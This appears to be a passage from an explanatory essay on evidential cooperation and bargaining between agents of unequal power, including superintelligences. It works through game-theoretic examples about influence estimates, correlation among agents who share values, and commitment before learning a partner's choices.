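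In game theory, a deal is in the *core* if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving to form a smaller deal of its own. Treutlein finds that the Nash solution sometimes falls outside the core. Strong agents may drop a weak agent if the general deal gives it so much that they would do better without it.

Whether any stable deal exists depends on how the remaining agents would respond if a subgroup left. Treutlein assumes that the benefits from different agents add up. If a departing subgroup expects the remaining agents to choose whichever of their own efficient strategies is worst for it, some stable deal always exists. If it expects each remaining agent to go back to pursuing its own goals, there may be none.

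A game from Finnveden shows how this can happen. Two agents each have a button that takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a third agent, and gives $3 to the other member of the pair. The third agent's button costs it $1 and gives the others $1 each. If only the pair press, they gain $2 each and the third agent loses $2. If all three press, the pair gain $3 each and the third agent loses $3, for a total of $3. The pair can get $4 between them without the third agent pressing, so any split of the $3 that gives them at least that much leaves the third agent with a loss.

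Finnveden thinks the procedure gives the wrong answer here, because it looks for a plan that benefits all three agents compared with no cooperation, while each member of the pair has good reason to follow a different procedure that leaves the third agent out. The third agent might then cooperate just to reduce its loss, perhaps from $2 to $1.50, in the hope that the others would share some of their gains.

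### Beliefs that nobody can check

All these deals depend on how much influence each agent thinks it has. Martín Soto argues that no objective standard settles such beliefs. An agent estimates its influence by comparing what its partner would do if the agent cooperated with what its partner would do if the agent defected. The agent will do only one of these, so it never finds out whether it was right about the other case. Two agents could come to agree on every mathematical fact they can check and still disagree about their influence on each other.

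In Soto's example, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate, but she predicts that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob believes he would have reciprocated, but he defects because she made no commitment. Nothing that happens proves either prediction wrong, so neither has a reason to change how they predict, and the same thing can happen again. Talking might not help, because if Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut", he still has to judge what she would do if he said it.

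The agents can disagree modestly about their influence and still reach a deal. In the constructed example, suppose the weaker agent still estimates its influence at 0.3 but the stronger estimates its own at 0.2. The product is then 1.2, and the stronger agent can give between a third and 40% of its full gift. If the stronger agent estimates its influence at 0.1, the product is 0.6 and no deal is possible. To find a share in the narrower range, the agents must also know each other's estimates, which they can only guess if they never meet.

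Soto proposes comparing the methods behind the estimates instead of the estimates themselves. Two agents could test their methods on many other mathematical questions and trust whichever predicts better. Ideally, they would merge their methods into a single logical inductor that learns from everything either of them has observed. Soto describes this for two agents who are already working together and want to estimate their influence on a third. Distant strangers would each have to carry out the merger alone, and an agent with much less computing time couldn't run the other's methods. The stronger agent might manage it, but that much calculation could also reveal what the weaker agent will do. Soto avoids this problem by assuming that the third agent is too complex for the other two to work out, which may not be true of a much weaker partner.

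Soto expects powerful agents to develop fairly similar methods, and puts the chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate for this reason at 20%, assuming coordination is all they want. That estimate doesn't cover pairs in which only one agent is a superintelligence.

### Agents who share one's values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should affect what humans or early AIs do, and probably doubts it for advanced superintelligences too. In the model of decision-making DiGiovanni sketches, agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

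Under Finnveden's test for large groups, if every agent has ten times as much influence on those who share its values as on those who don't, a deal requires the product of the two groups' leverages to exceed 100. The product is only 6 in the paperclip example and 20 in the constructed example. For two groups with leverages of 2 and 10 to make a deal, influence between the groups must be at least 22% as strong as influence within each group. Finnveden also expects influence to be stronger among similar agents, so the disagreement is partly about how much stronger it is.

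In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim gives reasons to think that the difference is large. For two agents' decisions to be correlated, both must accept a decision theory that takes correlation into account, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Even the same person on two different days may fail to meet these conditions, because their conclusions can depend on their mood or on who presented the argument. Agents that meet them probably have similar origins, just as two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, so they are likely to have similar values too. Jim adds that the values of any remaining partners would be so hard to predict that trying to help them would probably be wasted effort.

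The fragility of correlation alone isn't a decisive objection, because weakening every influence equally makes no difference in large groups. The argument from common origins is more damaging, since it implies that agents correlate less with strangers than with allies. This objection is weaker if agents with very different values would all see the same reason to follow an abstract procedure like Finnveden's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* relies on a similar hope, that many kinds of agent would find it natural to commit to helping everyone who makes the same commitment.

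One commenter there replies that intending to help others isn't the same as making one's future self do it. When the time comes to make a particular sacrifice, the agent's choice may be evidence only about the choices of others in similar situations. This is a serious problem for unequal agents, because their situations are the least alike.

### When the stronger agent learns more

A stronger agent is likely to keep learning about its partner. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* examines which discoveries would threaten cooperation between agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT). Learning how a partner reasons may raise or lower an agent's estimate of its influence on the partner, but on average leaves the estimate unchanged. For example, an influence estimated at 0.3 might be equally likely to turn out to be 0.6 or 0. Finnveden's proof assumes that neither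 agent can predict the other's choice or observe anything that depends on it. An agent that learns the choice itself loses all influence over it, as happened to Dai's stronger player when it simulated the weaker one.

An agent can also learn too much about its own bargaining position. In a constructed example, one of two agents will become powerful, each with a 50% chance, and will then be able to give the other 3 units of value by giving up 1. Each has an influence of 0.5 on the other. If they promise to give before they know who will be powerful, each loses an average of 0.5 and gains an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.75, so both benefit. Once they know, the powerful agent would lose 1 by giving and get nothing back, because the other has nothing to give.

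An agent that cooperates because of correlation has a reason to commit early, as in policy selection. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent designing its own successor would want the successor to keep helping those with whom the original agent was correlated, regardless of the successor's own correlations. An agent that did this before it became much stronger than its partners could keep cooperating with them afterwards. If it waited until it knew their choices, it would no longer have this reason to commit.

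If the stronger agent has learned the weaker one's choice, the weaker may influence the stronger, but not the reverse. One of the factors in Finnveden's test is then zero, so the two can't make a deal on their own. Three agents might still make a deal if their influence forms a circle. Suppose Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice, with none in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice gains nothing by sending money to Bob, since that suggests only that Bob will send money to Carol. She should send it to Carol, the agent who can influence her, because this is evidence that Bob will help the agent who can influence him, which is Alice. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents.

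Differences in computing time wouldn't produce such a circle. If each agent can work out the choices of every weaker agent, influence runs only from weaker agents to stronger ones.
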